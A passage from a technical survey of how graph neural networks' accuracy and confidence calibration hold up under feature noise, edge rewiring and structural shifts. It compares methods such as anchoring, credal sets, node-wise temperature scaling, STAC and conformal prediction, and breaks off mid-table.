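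Gosch and colleagues then measured how many links can change before a model's prediction does, relative to the node's number of links, and what share of this robustness lies beyond the point where the right answer changes. For example, if predictions stayed the same until changes reached 50% of a node's links, but the right answer changed at 35%, the excess 15 points would make the share 30%. For a GCN with centres half a standard deviation apart, the share was 30.3%. Every GNN they tested was over-robust whenever the links mattered for classification. When the features were almost uninformative, the GNNs' shares came close to the 43% of a model that ignores links.

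These figures depend on which links the researchers add. In this test, each new neighbour came from the other class but had features as similar as possible to the node's own. A GCN uses its neighbours' features but not their labels, so such a neighbour seems to confirm its prediction. The reference classifier uses the label, so it treats the link as evidence against that prediction. Part of the measured over-robustness therefore comes from the reference having more information than the GCN.

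The remedy Gosch and colleagues tried supports this reading. When they combined the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, the over-robust share fell from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of accuracy. With Nettack, an attack that searches for the links most likely to change the prediction, the share for the plain GCN was 11.4%. The same GCN's predictions can thus be too insensitive to some links and too sensitive to others.

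They also prove that a model doesn't have to trade accuracy against robustness when it classifies a newly added node. The most accurate possible classifier makes neither kind of mistake, because by definition it changes its answer exactly when the most probable class changes. The proof assumes that the family of models contains this classifier. The family of ordinary GNNs may not, because they don't use the known labels when they predict.

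Real graphs have no perfect reference, so the evidence from them is indirect. On CoraML, Gosch and colleagues linked nodes to more and more papers from one other class. For nodes that started with a single link, the typical GCN prediction survived more than ten such changes. A paper with one citation in its own field and ten in another has probably changed topic if the citations are real. But the new neighbours again had features similar to the node's own, and a paper with a very clear abstract might deserve its old label anyway, so Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness on this graph a conjecture.

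Their test covers only predicted classes, but the worked example also gives a standard for confidence. If the links are real, confidence should fall from 97% to 62% before the predicted class changes. A model that stayed 97% confident after two added links would still predict the right class, so it would not count as over-robust, but it would be badly overconfident.

When the attacks of Dang and colleagues add links to other classes, however, a model that lowers its confidence is doing what the axiom on conflict requires, and it is wrong only because the links are forged. If the error rate of the links is known, the response should be weaker. In the example, someone who knows that half the recorded links are errors should start at 85% confidence instead of 97%, and should then change that confidence less with each new link.

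## Benchmarks with realistic shifts

Random noise and random edges are easy to control, but many real shifts come from how people collect and label data. In a citation graph, a team may label the most famous papers first, or follow links outwards from one paper, and then use a model trained on those papers to classify the rest. The labelled papers then differ from the others, even though every abstract and link is correct. On benchmarks with shifts like these, GNNs are again often badly overconfident on unfamiliar data, though in some cases a plain GNN's uncertainty works much better than it does under artificial noise.

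### Splitting a graph by its structure

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, create such a shift in any graph. They compute a structural property for every node, rank the nodes by it, and treat one half as familiar and the other as shifted. A model trains on nodes drawn at random from the familiar half. The test compares other familiar nodes with the most extreme part of the shifted half. The three properties are:

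- Popularity: a node's PageRank, the share of time that a random walk over the links spends there. The model trains on popular nodes.
- Locality: the same share for a walk that keeps restarting from the most popular node. The model trains on that node's surroundings, which are what a crawler would find first.
- Density: the share of pairs among a node's neighbours that link to each other. The model trains on nodes in tightly knit groups.

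In the six-paper graph, a popularity split would put A, D and E in the training set, which cover both topics. A locality or density split would put A, B and C there, which are all about genetics, so astronomy papers would appear only in the test set. Real graphs are less extreme, but Bazhenov and colleagues also found that the locality split changed the mix of classes most and the popularity split hardly changed it.

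The table gives a plain GNN's results over eight citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

| Split | Average relative fall in accuracy | Largest fall | Average AUROC for shifted nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 10.0% (Amazon Computers) | 0.81 |
| Locality | 13.6% | 30.9% (Amazon Photos) | 0.86 |
| Density | 5.5% | 17.1% (CoraML) | 0.52 |

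On Amazon Photos, accuracy was 93.7% near the starting node and 64.7% far from it, and entropy detected the distant nodes with an AUROC of 0.93. On CoraML, using a GCN's low confidence to detect nodes with Gaussian noise gave an AUROC of only 0.09. Detection probably worked better on Amazon Photos because structural splits leave the features in their normal range, so the logits don't grow to extreme values.

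On average, entropy detects density shifts no better than chance. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute this to standard GNNs being unable to count triangles, which determine the density around a node. The failure is often harmless. On Coauthor Physics, the AUROC was 0.38 but accuracy fell by only 1.4%, while on CoraML, where accuracy fell most, the AUROC was 0.82. The result on Amazon Computers is more worrying, because the error rate doubled from 7% to 14% and the AUROC was 0.44, which means the model tended to be slightly more certain about shifted nodes than about familiar ones.

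The drop in performance also depends on how much of the graph is treated as familiar. When Bazhenov and colleagues raised that share from 50% to 90%, the average drop under the locality shift shrank from 13.6% to 1.0%, because the training nodes came from almost every region of the graph. However, the drop under the density shift grew to 10.6%, because only the most extreme nodes remained in the shifted part.

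These experiments measure accuracy and detection but not calibration, so they don't show whether confidence fell as far as accuracy did.

### Which methods held up

Bazhenov and colleagues compared six ways of training a classifier. Three were designed for shifted data, for example by making the classifier represent nodes from different parts of the graph similarly. Two simpler methods, an ensemble and Mixup, did best. Mixup trains on blends of two nodes and their labels. On shifted nodes, the ensemble had an average rank between 2.0 and 2.6, depending on the split, and Mixup between 2.1 and 3.3. The specialised methods ranked between 3.3 and 4.7.

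However, on the popularity split of Amazon Computers, Mixup classified only 67% of shifted nodes correctly, compared with 83% for the plain GNN. Small differences in average rank also mean little, because the ranks are based partly on published accuracies for the plain GNN and the ensemble on Coauthor Physics that are exact copies of those on Coauthor CS.

Simple scores also did well at detection. On the popularity and locality splits, GPN beat the plain GNN's entropy only on PubMed. GPN's evidence comes from the nodes' own features, so it has little information for detecting a shift when features look normal and only a node's position in the graph is unusual.

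Another experiment modified the GNN to keep a node's own information more separate from its neighbours'. This usually raised accuracy on shifted nodes but made them harder to detect, which Bazhenov and colleagues interpret as a trade-off. On the popularity split of Coauthor CS, accuracy on shifted nodes rose from 90.7% to 95.0%, while the AUROC for detecting them fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The lower AUROC is not necessarily a loss, because the modified model was nearly as accurate on shifted nodes as on familiar ones (95.4%) and so had almost no reason to be less certain about them. On the locality split of Amazon Photos, the modification lowered both accuracy on shifted nodes (from 65% to 57%) and the AUROC (from 0.93 to 0.83).

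### More expressive models on rotated digits

In *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) measured whether more expressive GNNs, which can tell apart graphs that simpler GNNs cannot, are better calibrated under a shift. Their main test is graph classification, in which a model gives one label to a whole graph.

Each graph represents an image of a handwritten digit. An algorithm divides the image into patches of similar pixels, which become the nodes, and links each patch to its nearest neighbours. The models trained only on upright digits. For the test, Trivedi and colleagues rotated the images before building the graphs, which changes both the nodes and the edges but not the digit.

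The table compares GatedGCN, an ordinary GNN, with GPS, a graph transformer in which every node can use information from every other node. The last column adds G-ΔUQ, the researchers' own method. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Rotation | GatedGCN | GPS | GatedGCN with G-ΔUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 92%, 0.059 | 95%, 0.044 | 89%, 0.029 |
| 25° | 83%, 0.126 | 87%, 0.108 | 79%, 0.069 |
| 40° | 68%, 0.245 | 69%, 0.273 | 64%, 0.162 |

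GPS is slightly more accurate than GatedGCN at every rotation, but it is better calibrated only under small rotations and worse calibrated at 40°. If GatedGCN was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence at 40° was about 92%, close to its accuracy on upright digits. Positional encodings, extra features that describe each node's place in the graph, lowered ECE at 40° only from 0.245 to 0.240. A temperature fitted on upright digits lowered it only to 0.233.

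In an earlier version of the paper, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023) rotated digits by up to 180° and found GPS noticeably worse calibrated at 60° and beyond. Making the model deeper changed calibration little, and making it wider slightly worsened calibration at 90° and 180°. The largest rotations are a flawed test because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. A model that confidently predicts a 9 is marked wrong, so part of the measured overconfidence comes from the labels. The 2024 version stops at 40° for this reason.

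### How anchoring works

G-ΔUQ imitates an ensemble with a single network. It describes each input relative to a random reference point, called an anchor, and measures how much the prediction depends on the choice of anchor. For node classification, the steps are:

1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of the training nodes.
2. During training, draw a random anchor c for each node and replace the node's features x with the pair (x − c, c). The pair contains the same information as x, but the network has to learn to give the right answer whichever anchor it receives.
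3. At test time, draw ten anchors and run the network once with each, using the same anchor for all nodes.
4. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions, and report μ × (1 − σ) as the confidence.

If the ten predictions for genetics average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the reported confidence is 0.81. The idea is that the network has learned to compensate for the anchor on familiar inputs, but the ten predictions will differ on unfamiliar ones.

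When all ten predictions agree on a wrong answer, σ is close to zero and the method corrects nothing. This failure is likely with extreme features, by the same argument that Hein and colleagues used for ReLU networks. Anchors come from the range of the training features, so if x is very large, x − c is almost the same for every anchor, and all ten predictions approach full confidence in the same class.

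For graph classification, Trivedi and colleagues can apply the anchor later in the network. In the version they use most, the GNN first combines all its node vectors into one vector for the graph, and the anchor is the vector of another graph in the same batch. Only the final classifier depends on the anchor, so the method also works with a pretrained GNN. This version lowered the ECE of a pretrained GPS model at 40° from 0.273 to 0.217.

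### What anchoring gained

At 40°, anchoring cut GatedGCN's ECE by a third but also lowered its accuracy by four points. An ordinary ensemble of GatedGCNs had an ECE of 0.185 and an accuracy of 73%, so a user who can run several networks gets much more accurate predictions than from one anchored network, with slightly worse calibration. An ensemble of anchored networks lowered ECE to 0.114. Trivedi and colleagues write that anchored ensembles are also more accurate than ordinary ones, but they report an accuracy of 66% for this one.

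They also tested a pure feature shift by adding Gaussian noise to the patches' pixel values without changing the links. The results followed the same pattern as in the node experiments.

| Standard deviation of noise | GatedGCN: accuracy, ECE | With G-ΔUQ: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74%, 0.19 | 77%, 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 48%, 0.41 | 54%, 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 29%, 0.61 | 36%, 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 20%, 0.71 | 25%, 0.53 |

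Underconfidence can add at most the model's accuracy to its ECE, so at least 0.51 of GatedGCN's 0.71 in the last row comes from overconfidence. Anchoring works well under mild noise but much less well under strong noise, which is consistent with the argument about extreme features.

For node classification, Trivedi and colleagues used the Graph Out-of-Distribution (GOOD) benchmark, which separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the label does not, from concept shift, where that relation changes. The graphs are a large version of Cora with 19,793 papers, split by the papers' number of links or by their words; WebKB, a set of web pages split by university; and CBAS, a synthetic graph split by a colour feature. The table shows results on shifted nodes, without and with anchoring.

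| Graph and split | Shift | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, links | Covariate | 47.0% → 51.8% | 0.35 → 0.14 |
| | Concept | 58.1% → 59.5% | 0.31 → 0.13 |
| Cora, words | Covariate | 60.3% → 63.3% | 0.26 → 0.12 |
| | Concept | 60.7% → 62.8% | 0.28 → 0.11 |
| WebKB, university | Covariate | 12.2% → 11.5% | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| | Concept | 25.3% → 28.1% | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| CBAS, colour | Covariate | 70.3% → 74.6% | 0.27 → 0.17 |
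| | Concept | 83.0% → 82.9% | 0.17 → 0.15 |

ECE fell in all eight cases, and by more than half on Cora. On WebKB, both models still made wrong predictions with high confidence for most pages from universities not seen in training, although these test sets contain only 126 and 109 pages.

These node results are limited because Trivedi and colleagues did not compare anchoring with an ensemble in these experiments and reported calibration only for shifted nodes. Multiplying confidence by 1 − σ can only lower it, which helps an overconfident model but could worsen the calibration of a GNN that is underconfident before the shift, as many are.

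The gains were smaller in graph classification. Anchoring lowered ECE on five of six GOOD tests, but the reduction exceeded 0.02 only on the two that used coloured digits. In four of eight tests, anchoring also made shifted graphs harder to detect from the model's confidence, so better calibration did not always bring better detection.

Another test used chemical compounds and proteins, with models trained on the smaller half of the graphs and tested on the largest tenth. Some version of anchoring always gave the best accuracy and ECE, but the best layer for the anchor varied, and users would have to choose it without labelled examples of the shifted data. The split also changes the mix of classes, so the results reflect both graph size and class mix. In NCI1, a set of compounds, one class makes up 62% of the small graphs and 19% of the largest.

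### Leaving out whole classes

In the most common benchmark for uncertainty on graphs, researchers hide all labels of a few classes during training and check whether the model is more uncertain about nodes of those classes. For the six papers, they would add virology papers to the graph, train only on the genetics and astronomy labels, and check whether the model is more uncertain about the virology papers. The test is realistic in one respect, because new topics appear in citation networks and new kinds of fraud appear in payment networks.

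Hiding a class, such as virology papers, differs from damaging features or edges in three ways. A model should always be highly uncertain about a virology paper, but not about a genetics paper with a garbled abstract whose neighbours still reveal its topic. In a homophilic graph, the model can also recognise the virology papers as a group, whereas faulty abstracts may be scattered among sound ones. Finally, the hidden nodes usually stay in the graph during training, and only their labels are missing.

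A score can therefore pass one test and fail the other, as a GCN's energy score did on CoraML with Gaussian noise. Random rewiring could also stop a score from detecting left-out classes it would otherwise detect, as in the earlier example with the virology papers.

### Predicting a set of probabilities

Two newer methods that rely on this test replace the single probability with a range. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (Tolloso and Bacciu, 2025) trains a GNN to predict a credal set, a set of plausible class distributions. For each class, the network outputs a logit and a margin around it. A modified softmax then computes the class's lowest probability from its own lowest logit and the other classes' highest logits, and its highest probability from its own highest logit and the other classes' lowest logits.

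Paper A's logits of 2.5 and 0.5 gave 88% for genetics. With margins of 0.5 around those logits, the range is 73% to 95%. Tolloso and Bacciu take the highest entropy in the set of predictions as total uncertainty (0.58 nats here), the lowest as aleatoric (0.19), and the difference as epistemic (0.39). If the margins grow to 2, the range becomes 12% to 99.8%, and epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.68. Aleatoric uncertainty falls to 0.02 because the wider set includes a nearly certain prediction, so under this definition a node can count as unambiguous even when the model has almost no information about it.

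The margins come from a training loss with two parts. One fits the upper probabilities to all training nodes, and the other fits the lower probabilities to only the hardest ones. The gap between the upper and lower probabilities is meant to reflect how much harder future data might be. The network also uses a node's representations from all layers together, as in JLDE, the method of Fuchsgruber and colleagues for heterophilic graphs.

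*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model assign probability to groups of classes. If it assigns 0.6 to genetics, 0.1 to astronomy and 0.3 to "genetics or astronomy", the probability of genetics is between 0.6 and 0.9. To give a single probability, the model splits the 0.3 equally between the two classes, so genetics gets 0.75. The width of the range, here 0.3, measures epistemic uncertainty.

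The training target casts doubt on that measure. For every group of classes, the model learns to predict whether the group contains the true class. A model that learned this perfectly would give each group the probability that it contains the true class. If a paper has a 0.7 probability of being genetics and 0.3 of being astronomy, "genetics or astronomy" would get 1, the sum of the two, and no extra probability would be assigned to the group itself. The width would be zero even if the model had seen very few such papers. So a wide range shows that the model has not fitted the target exactly, and nothing in the loss makes this happen more often on unfamiliar nodes.

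### Results and the part homophily plays

The table gives AUROCs for detecting left-out classes. For methods with two scores, it lists the aleatoric score first and the epistemic score second, except for the random-set GNN, where it lists only the better one. GNNSafe is the energy-based method that spreads scores along edges.

| Graph | GNNSafe | Ensemble | Credal GNN | Random-set GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
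| Chameleon (heterophilic) | 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Squirrel (heterophilic) | 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ArXiv by date (heterophilic) | 0.35 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Patents by date (heterophilic) | 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Coauthor CS (homophilic) | 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Reddit2 (homophilic) | 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.67 |

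Which method works depends largely on homophily. GNNSafe is excellent on Coauthor CS, where authors in a left-out field mostly write with one another. On Patents, where the classes are grant dates and patents cite work from other periods, spreading scores along edges mixes those of known and unknown nodes, and GNNSafe's AUROC falls to 0.27. The credal GNN does not rely on neighbours being alike and does better on the heterophilic graphs, but it does worse than an ordinary ensemble on both homophilic ones.

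Tolloso and Bacciu count their model as the best on all four heterophilic graphs. This ranking depends on choosing the better of the model's two scores for each graph, which requires labelled examples of the unknown classes. If a user chooses the epistemic score in advance, the ensemble slightly outperforms their model on both date-based graphs. Chameleon and Squirrel are also weak evidence because they contain duplicate nodes that can appear in both the training and test data, a criticism that Woodley and colleagues acknowledge.

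The random-set GNN does well on Chameleon and ArXiv but performs at chance level on Patents. On Reddit2, it reaches 0.67, while a GNN with a graph-based recalibration method reaches 0.91.

Woodley and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.31 on Roman Empire for a baseline modelled on JLDE, far below the 0.77 that Fuchsgruber and colleagues had reported for JLDE itself. The choice of left-out classes or the details of the implementation could explain the difference. Either way, an AUROC for left-out classes may not carry over from one study's set-up to another's.

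### Driving scenes

Woodley and colleagues also tested the random-set GNN on two collections of recorded driving scenes, ROAD and nuScenes. Each graph covers a few moments of traffic. Its nodes are road users and the scenes that contain them, and some edges connect the same road user at successive moments. The model predicts the type of each road user. The comparison model has the same layers but an ordinary softmax output.

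The first test left two of the ten ROAD classes out of training. On the known classes, the random-set GNN and the softmax model both had an accuracy of about 75%, but the random-set GNN had a lower ECE (0.13 against 0.18). The entropy of its predictions detected the unknown classes with an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.43 for softmax. The width of its probability range, which measures epistemic uncertainty, had an AUROC of only 0.34. This width should be larger for unknown classes, but it averaged 0.017 for them and 0.094 for known ones.

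On nuScenes, the random-set GNN was more accurate than softmax (59% against 42%), but its probabilities carried almost no information. Its negative log-likelihood (2.079) and Brier score (0.875), two measures of the quality of predicted probabilities where lower is better, are exactly what a model would get by giving each of the eight classes the same probability. Softmax did much worse on negative log-likelihood (7.047) and slightly worse on Brier score (0.905). The random-set GNN's entropy detected unknown classes no better than chance.

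The hardest test was to train a model on ROAD and use it on nuScenes. The softmax model's average entropy was 0.33 nats on ROAD and less than a billionth of a nat on nuScenes, so it was almost completely certain about data from a different source. Entropy detected the nuScenes nodes with an AUROC of 0.001. Woodley and colleagues write that the random-set GNN avoided this collapse, but its AUROC was 0.053 and its average entropy on nuScenes was about 0.0000002 nats.

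These figures closely resemble the result for energy under Gaussian noise, but they come from recorded traffic. They may exaggerate the danger of moving a model to another city, because the input format changed along with the traffic. ROAD graphs have 37 features per node, while nuScenes graphs have 10. A deployed system would probably reject such input before it reached the model.

### From benchmarks to systems in use

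The driving scenes, web pages and compounds are all real data, but researchers decided afterwards which part to call shifted. Of these studies, the one by Bazhenov and colleagues comes closest to a natural process, through a comparison with OGBN Arxiv, which has a standard split by publication date. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, which gives them a higher PageRank, so a split by popularity imitates one effect of time. Bazhenov and colleagues would prefer natural shifts to constructed ones, but most graphs lack the dates or other records needed to define them.

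None of these studies tracks a fraud detector, traffic forecaster or drug-screening model after its release, so they don't show how quickly calibration worsens as the graph changes or how often features and edges change together.

They also don't show how useful an alarm would be in general, because that depends on how rare shifted nodes are. The main test of Bazhenov and colleagues has four shifted nodes for every familiar one. If an alarm caught 80% of shifted nodes and wrongly flagged 20% of familiar ones, 94% of its alarms in that test would be correct. In a payment network where one account in a hundred has shifted, 4% of its alarms would be correct.

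## Repairing confidence after a shift: recalibration and prediction sets

GNNs are usually underconfident before any shift, so a correction fitted then tends to raise their confidence, which worsens calibration if noise or rewiring later makes them overconfident. Using labels from the changed graph solves most of this problem. It is harder to solve without new labels, and the one method designed for that case made calibration worse on all five real graphs in its own test.

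### Underconfidence before the shift

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, trained GCNs and graph attention networks on four citation graphs and sorted the predictions into 20 bins by confidence. In most bins, the models were underconfident, with accuracy higher than confidence. On Cora, with 20 labelled papers per topic, the GCN's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.135. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, also found underconfidence on most of seven graphs, while an image classifier they trained for comparison was overconfident. The exception was Coauthor Physics, where the GCN was well calibrated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can only partly explain the underconfidence.

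Underconfidence wastes reviewers' time and also affects self-training, where a model adds its own most confident predictions to its training labels. On Cora, self-training raised a GCN's accuracy from 81.6% to 82.3% with uncorrected confidence, and to 83.1% when Wang and colleagues corrected the confidence first.

### One temperature for the whole graph

Researchers usually choose the temperature T, which divides all the logits, by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled nodes held out from training. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p over these nodes, where p is the probability the model gives to a node's true class.

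Suppose a two-class GNN has a calibration slope of 1.5, so the true log-odds are 1.5 times the stated ones. A prediction with a logit gap of 2 has 88% confidence but is right 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to T = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 widens the gap to 3, which gives the correct 95%.

Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error on many graphs. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) found that it usually gave the best results of the existing methods, but that none was good enough on the study's hardest task, the Friendster social network. Many predictions there were close to random guesses. Because these predictions dominated both the fitting of the temperature T and the expected calibration error (ECE), the more confident predictions stayed miscalibrated even when the overall ECE was low.

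### A temperature for each node

A single temperature gives two nodes with the same logits the same confidence, even if only one of them resembles its neighbours. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed CaGCN, which uses a second GCN to compute a temperature for each node from the first GCN's logits for that node and its neighbours. The temperatures are all positive, so the predicted classes stay the same.

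CaGCN assumes that in a well-calibrated model, linked nodes have similar confidence. As evidence, Wang and colleagues added up the differences in confidence across Cora's edges and found that temperature scaling reduced the total from 240 to 172. This is weak support, because any correction that pushes most confidences towards 100% also brings them closer together.

Hsu and colleagues looked for more specific causes. Nodes close to training nodes were better calibrated, as were nodes whose neighbours had the same predicted class. Nodes less confident than their neighbours were worse calibrated. Their method, GATS, builds these findings into a formula for the temperature of node i:

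T_i = T_0 + average over 8 heads of softplus(ω × r_i + Σ_j α_ij γ_j τ_j)

- T_0 corrects the general underconfidence.
- r_i is the node's confidence minus the mean confidence of its neighbours, and ω is a trained weight.
- τ_j is a contribution from node j, calculated from its logits after rescaling them to between 0 and 1 and sorting them. The sum runs over node i and its neighbours.
- α_ij gives more weight to neighbours with similar outputs.
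- γ_j adjusts the contribution of training nodes and their neighbours.

Softplus, log(1 + e^x), keeps the result positive. The eight heads repeat the calculation, each with its own trained weights for τ. On Cora, the whole method has 60 parameters.

*GETS* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds node features and degree to the inputs. It trains seven small GNNs, one for each combination of logits, features and degree. Another component chooses the two most suitable GNNs for each node and takes a weighted average of their corrected logits.

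The table gives ECE in percent for GCNs in the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, who fitted every method on 10% of the nodes.

| Graph | Nodes for fitting | Uncorrected | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS | GETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 271 | 22.62 | 2.31 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 2.29 |
| CiteSeer | 333 | 20.51 | 3.10 | 2.79 | 3.36 | 2.50 |
| Coauthor CS | 1,833 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
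| PubMed | 1,972 | 13.26 | 2.45 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
| OGBN Arxiv | 16,934 | 9.90 | 9.17 | 2.32 | 2.97 | 1.85 |

Fitting a single temperature for all nodes removes nine-tenths of the expected calibration error (ECE) on Cora, where GETS adds almost no further improvement, but it barely helps on OGBN Arxiv, where all three graph methods cut ECE by more than two-thirds. OGBN Arxiv has far more labelled nodes for fitting, and its nodes may also differ more in how reliable their predictions are.

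A later comparison is less favourable to the complex methods. Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, tested twelve calibrators on seven graphs, fitting them on 5% of the nodes. GATS had the best average rank by ECE, while CaGCN and GETS both ranked below scaling with a single temperature. On Cora, GETS had about 140,000 parameters and was fitted to 134 labelled nodes. Huang did not retune GETS, so the ranking may understate how well it can calibrate. Huang also notes that GETS can change predicted classes, although Zhuang and colleagues describe it as preserving them.

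Huang's own method, ISTS, sets each node's temperature with a twelve-parameter linear formula. Its inputs include confidence, agreement with neighbours, degree and distance to the nearest labelled node. ISTS had the best average rank for negative log-likelihood. Its average ECE was 1.89%, compared with 2.14% for a single temperature. When fewer than about 100 labelled nodes were available for fitting, none of the node-wise methods tested beat a single temperature.

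Errors are larger than average in some parts of a graph. On two co-purchase graphs, predictions for nodes at least three links away from any labelled node were still overconfident by 16 to 27 percentage points after temperature scaling. ISTS reduced this to between 8 and 18 points. These nodes resemble the distant ones in the locality splits of Bazhenov and colleagues, where accuracy fell most.

### Why a correction fitted before the shift fails

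All these methods estimate how reliable the model is on the graph that supplied the labels. If half of that graph's edges are later rewired at random, the slope in the earlier example falls from 1.5 to 0.64. A logit gap of 2 still gives an uncorrected confidence of 88%, but such predictions are now right 78% of the time. Applying the old temperature of 0.67 raises the confidence to 95%, increasing the overconfidence from 10 points to 17. The same thing happened on Roman Empire in Bahi's noise test.

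More labels from the original graph would not help, because they contain no information about the changed graph. Node-wise temperatures adjust when the graph changes, because their inputs change too, but their training does not ensure that the adjustment is correct.

The formulas for GATS and CaGCN show how each responds to extreme features. GATS rescales the logits to between 0 and 1 before computing temperatures from them, so the temperatures stay bounded and confidence still tends to 100% as the logits grow. CaGCN uses the raw logits, so if a fault multiplies the logits of a whole neighbourhood by a large factor, the output of its second GCN, before the softplus, is multiplied by about the same factor. If that output is positive, the temperature grows with the logits and confidence levels off. If it is negative, the temperature goes to zero and confidence reaches 100% even faster. The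 sign depends on weights that CaGCN learned from ordinary nodes.

Direct tests of these calibrators under shift are rare, and Bahi notes that their developers validated them only on unshifted data. Huang ran one such test on a task other than node classification, in which a network divides 3D shapes into parts. Huang fitted the calibrators on clean shapes, then jittered or removed points, and ISTS still had the lowest negative log-likelihood. This result ranks the methods but does not show that any of them stayed well calibrated.

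### STAC: matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

Bahi's method, STAC, tries to choose a temperature for the changed graph without labels from it. It relies on the fact that a calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. If accuracy were known to be 70% and mean confidence was 85%, one could raise the temperature until mean confidence fell to 70%. STAC therefore has to estimate only one number:

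1. On the original graph, set a confidence threshold so that the share of nodes above it matches the model's accuracy there.
2. On the changed graph, use the share of nodes above the same threshold as one estimate of accuracy.
3. Run the model six to ten times with small changes to the features and edges. Use the average agreement between runs as another estimate.
4. Keep the lower estimate.
5. Find the temperature at which mean confidence equals it.

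The model itself does not change, and the procedure takes seconds on an ordinary processor, even for tens of thousands of nodes.

STAC worked fairly well on synthetic graphs with a feature shift, where the GCN's accuracy fell to 61% and its ECE was 0.203. STAC lowered the ECE to 0.100, compared with 0.191 for a temperature from the original graph and 0.024 for one fitted with labels from the changed graph.

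The results on five real graphs with noisy features were much worse. The table gives ECE.

| Graph | Uncorrected | Temperature from original labels | STAC | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| Amazon Ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| Tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| Minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
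| Questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

STAC did worse than no correction on all five graphs, and worse than the outdated temperature from the original graph on four of them. One temperature fitted to new labels reduced ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024, so a single temperature is an adequate correction, and the problem is choosing its value.

On Amazon Ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38. STAC sets mean confidence to its estimate, and ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The ECE must therefore be at least 0.43, which is almost exactly the value in the table. The uncorrected model had an ECE of 0.085, so its mean confidence was within 9 points of its accuracy and would have been a far more accurate estimate. STAC keeps the lower of its two estimates, so both must have been 0.81 or higher.

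### Why accuracy is hard to estimate without labels

The solvable model with ten neighbours per paper shows how the threshold estimate goes wrong. Accuracy on the original graph is 93%, so the threshold is set at 68%, the confidence that 93% of papers exceed. The next figures come from extending Bahi's equations to the share of papers above this threshold.

| Change | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
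|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| Half the edges rewired at random | 85% | 75% |
| Noise variance five times the original | 92% | 79% |

Feature noise hardly changes how many papers are above the threshold, for the same reason it hardly changes mean confidence. The estimate therefore misses nearly all of the loss.

Agreement between runs has a different weakness, which is that it reveals mistakes only when they vary from run to run. A model that makes the same mistake every time produces complete agreement. For example, small changes to the word counts in B's faulty file would not alter its wrong label.

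After some shifts, no method that uses only the unlabelled graph can reliably estimate the model's accuracy. In the six-paper example, accuracy after the rewiring is 67% if A's new links are errors and 83% if A's subject has changed. The graph is the same in both cases, so any such method must return the same estimate for both.

Bahi suggests that an estimate designed for graphs, perhaps using the anchoring method of Trivedi and colleagues, would do better, but has not tested this. Labelling a small random sample of nodes from the changed graph is more reliable. If the true accuracy is 38%, a sample of 100 nodes estimates it with a standard error of about 5 points, whereas STAC's estimate was off by 43 points. The sample has to be random, so it can't be made up of cases that reviewers chose because they looked suspicious.

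Even an accurate estimate corrects only the average confidence. Bahi also tested a shift that damaged a random half of the nodes. For this, STAC gained an optional stage that adjusts each node's temperature using signs such as disagreement with neighbours. The stage barely improved the ranking of wrong predictions above right ones, and a version that ignored graph structure did about as well.

### Sets of labels instead of probabilities

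Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) describes the two usual measures of such a method, coverage (the probability that the set contains the true label) and efficiency (the average size of the set). A method that always lists every label has perfect coverage but doesn't narrow down the possible labels.

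The standard procedure, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled nodes that the model did not train on, called the calibration nodes.
2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true class.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
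4. For a new node, include every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose an editor has nine calibration papers and wants 80% coverage. The threshold is the eighth-smallest score, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the sorted scores are 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, the threshold is 0.60, so a set includes every topic with a probability of at least 40%. The table applies this rule to the six papers before and after the faults described earlier, with the true topics unchanged.

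| Paper | True topic | Before | B's features damaged | A's links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
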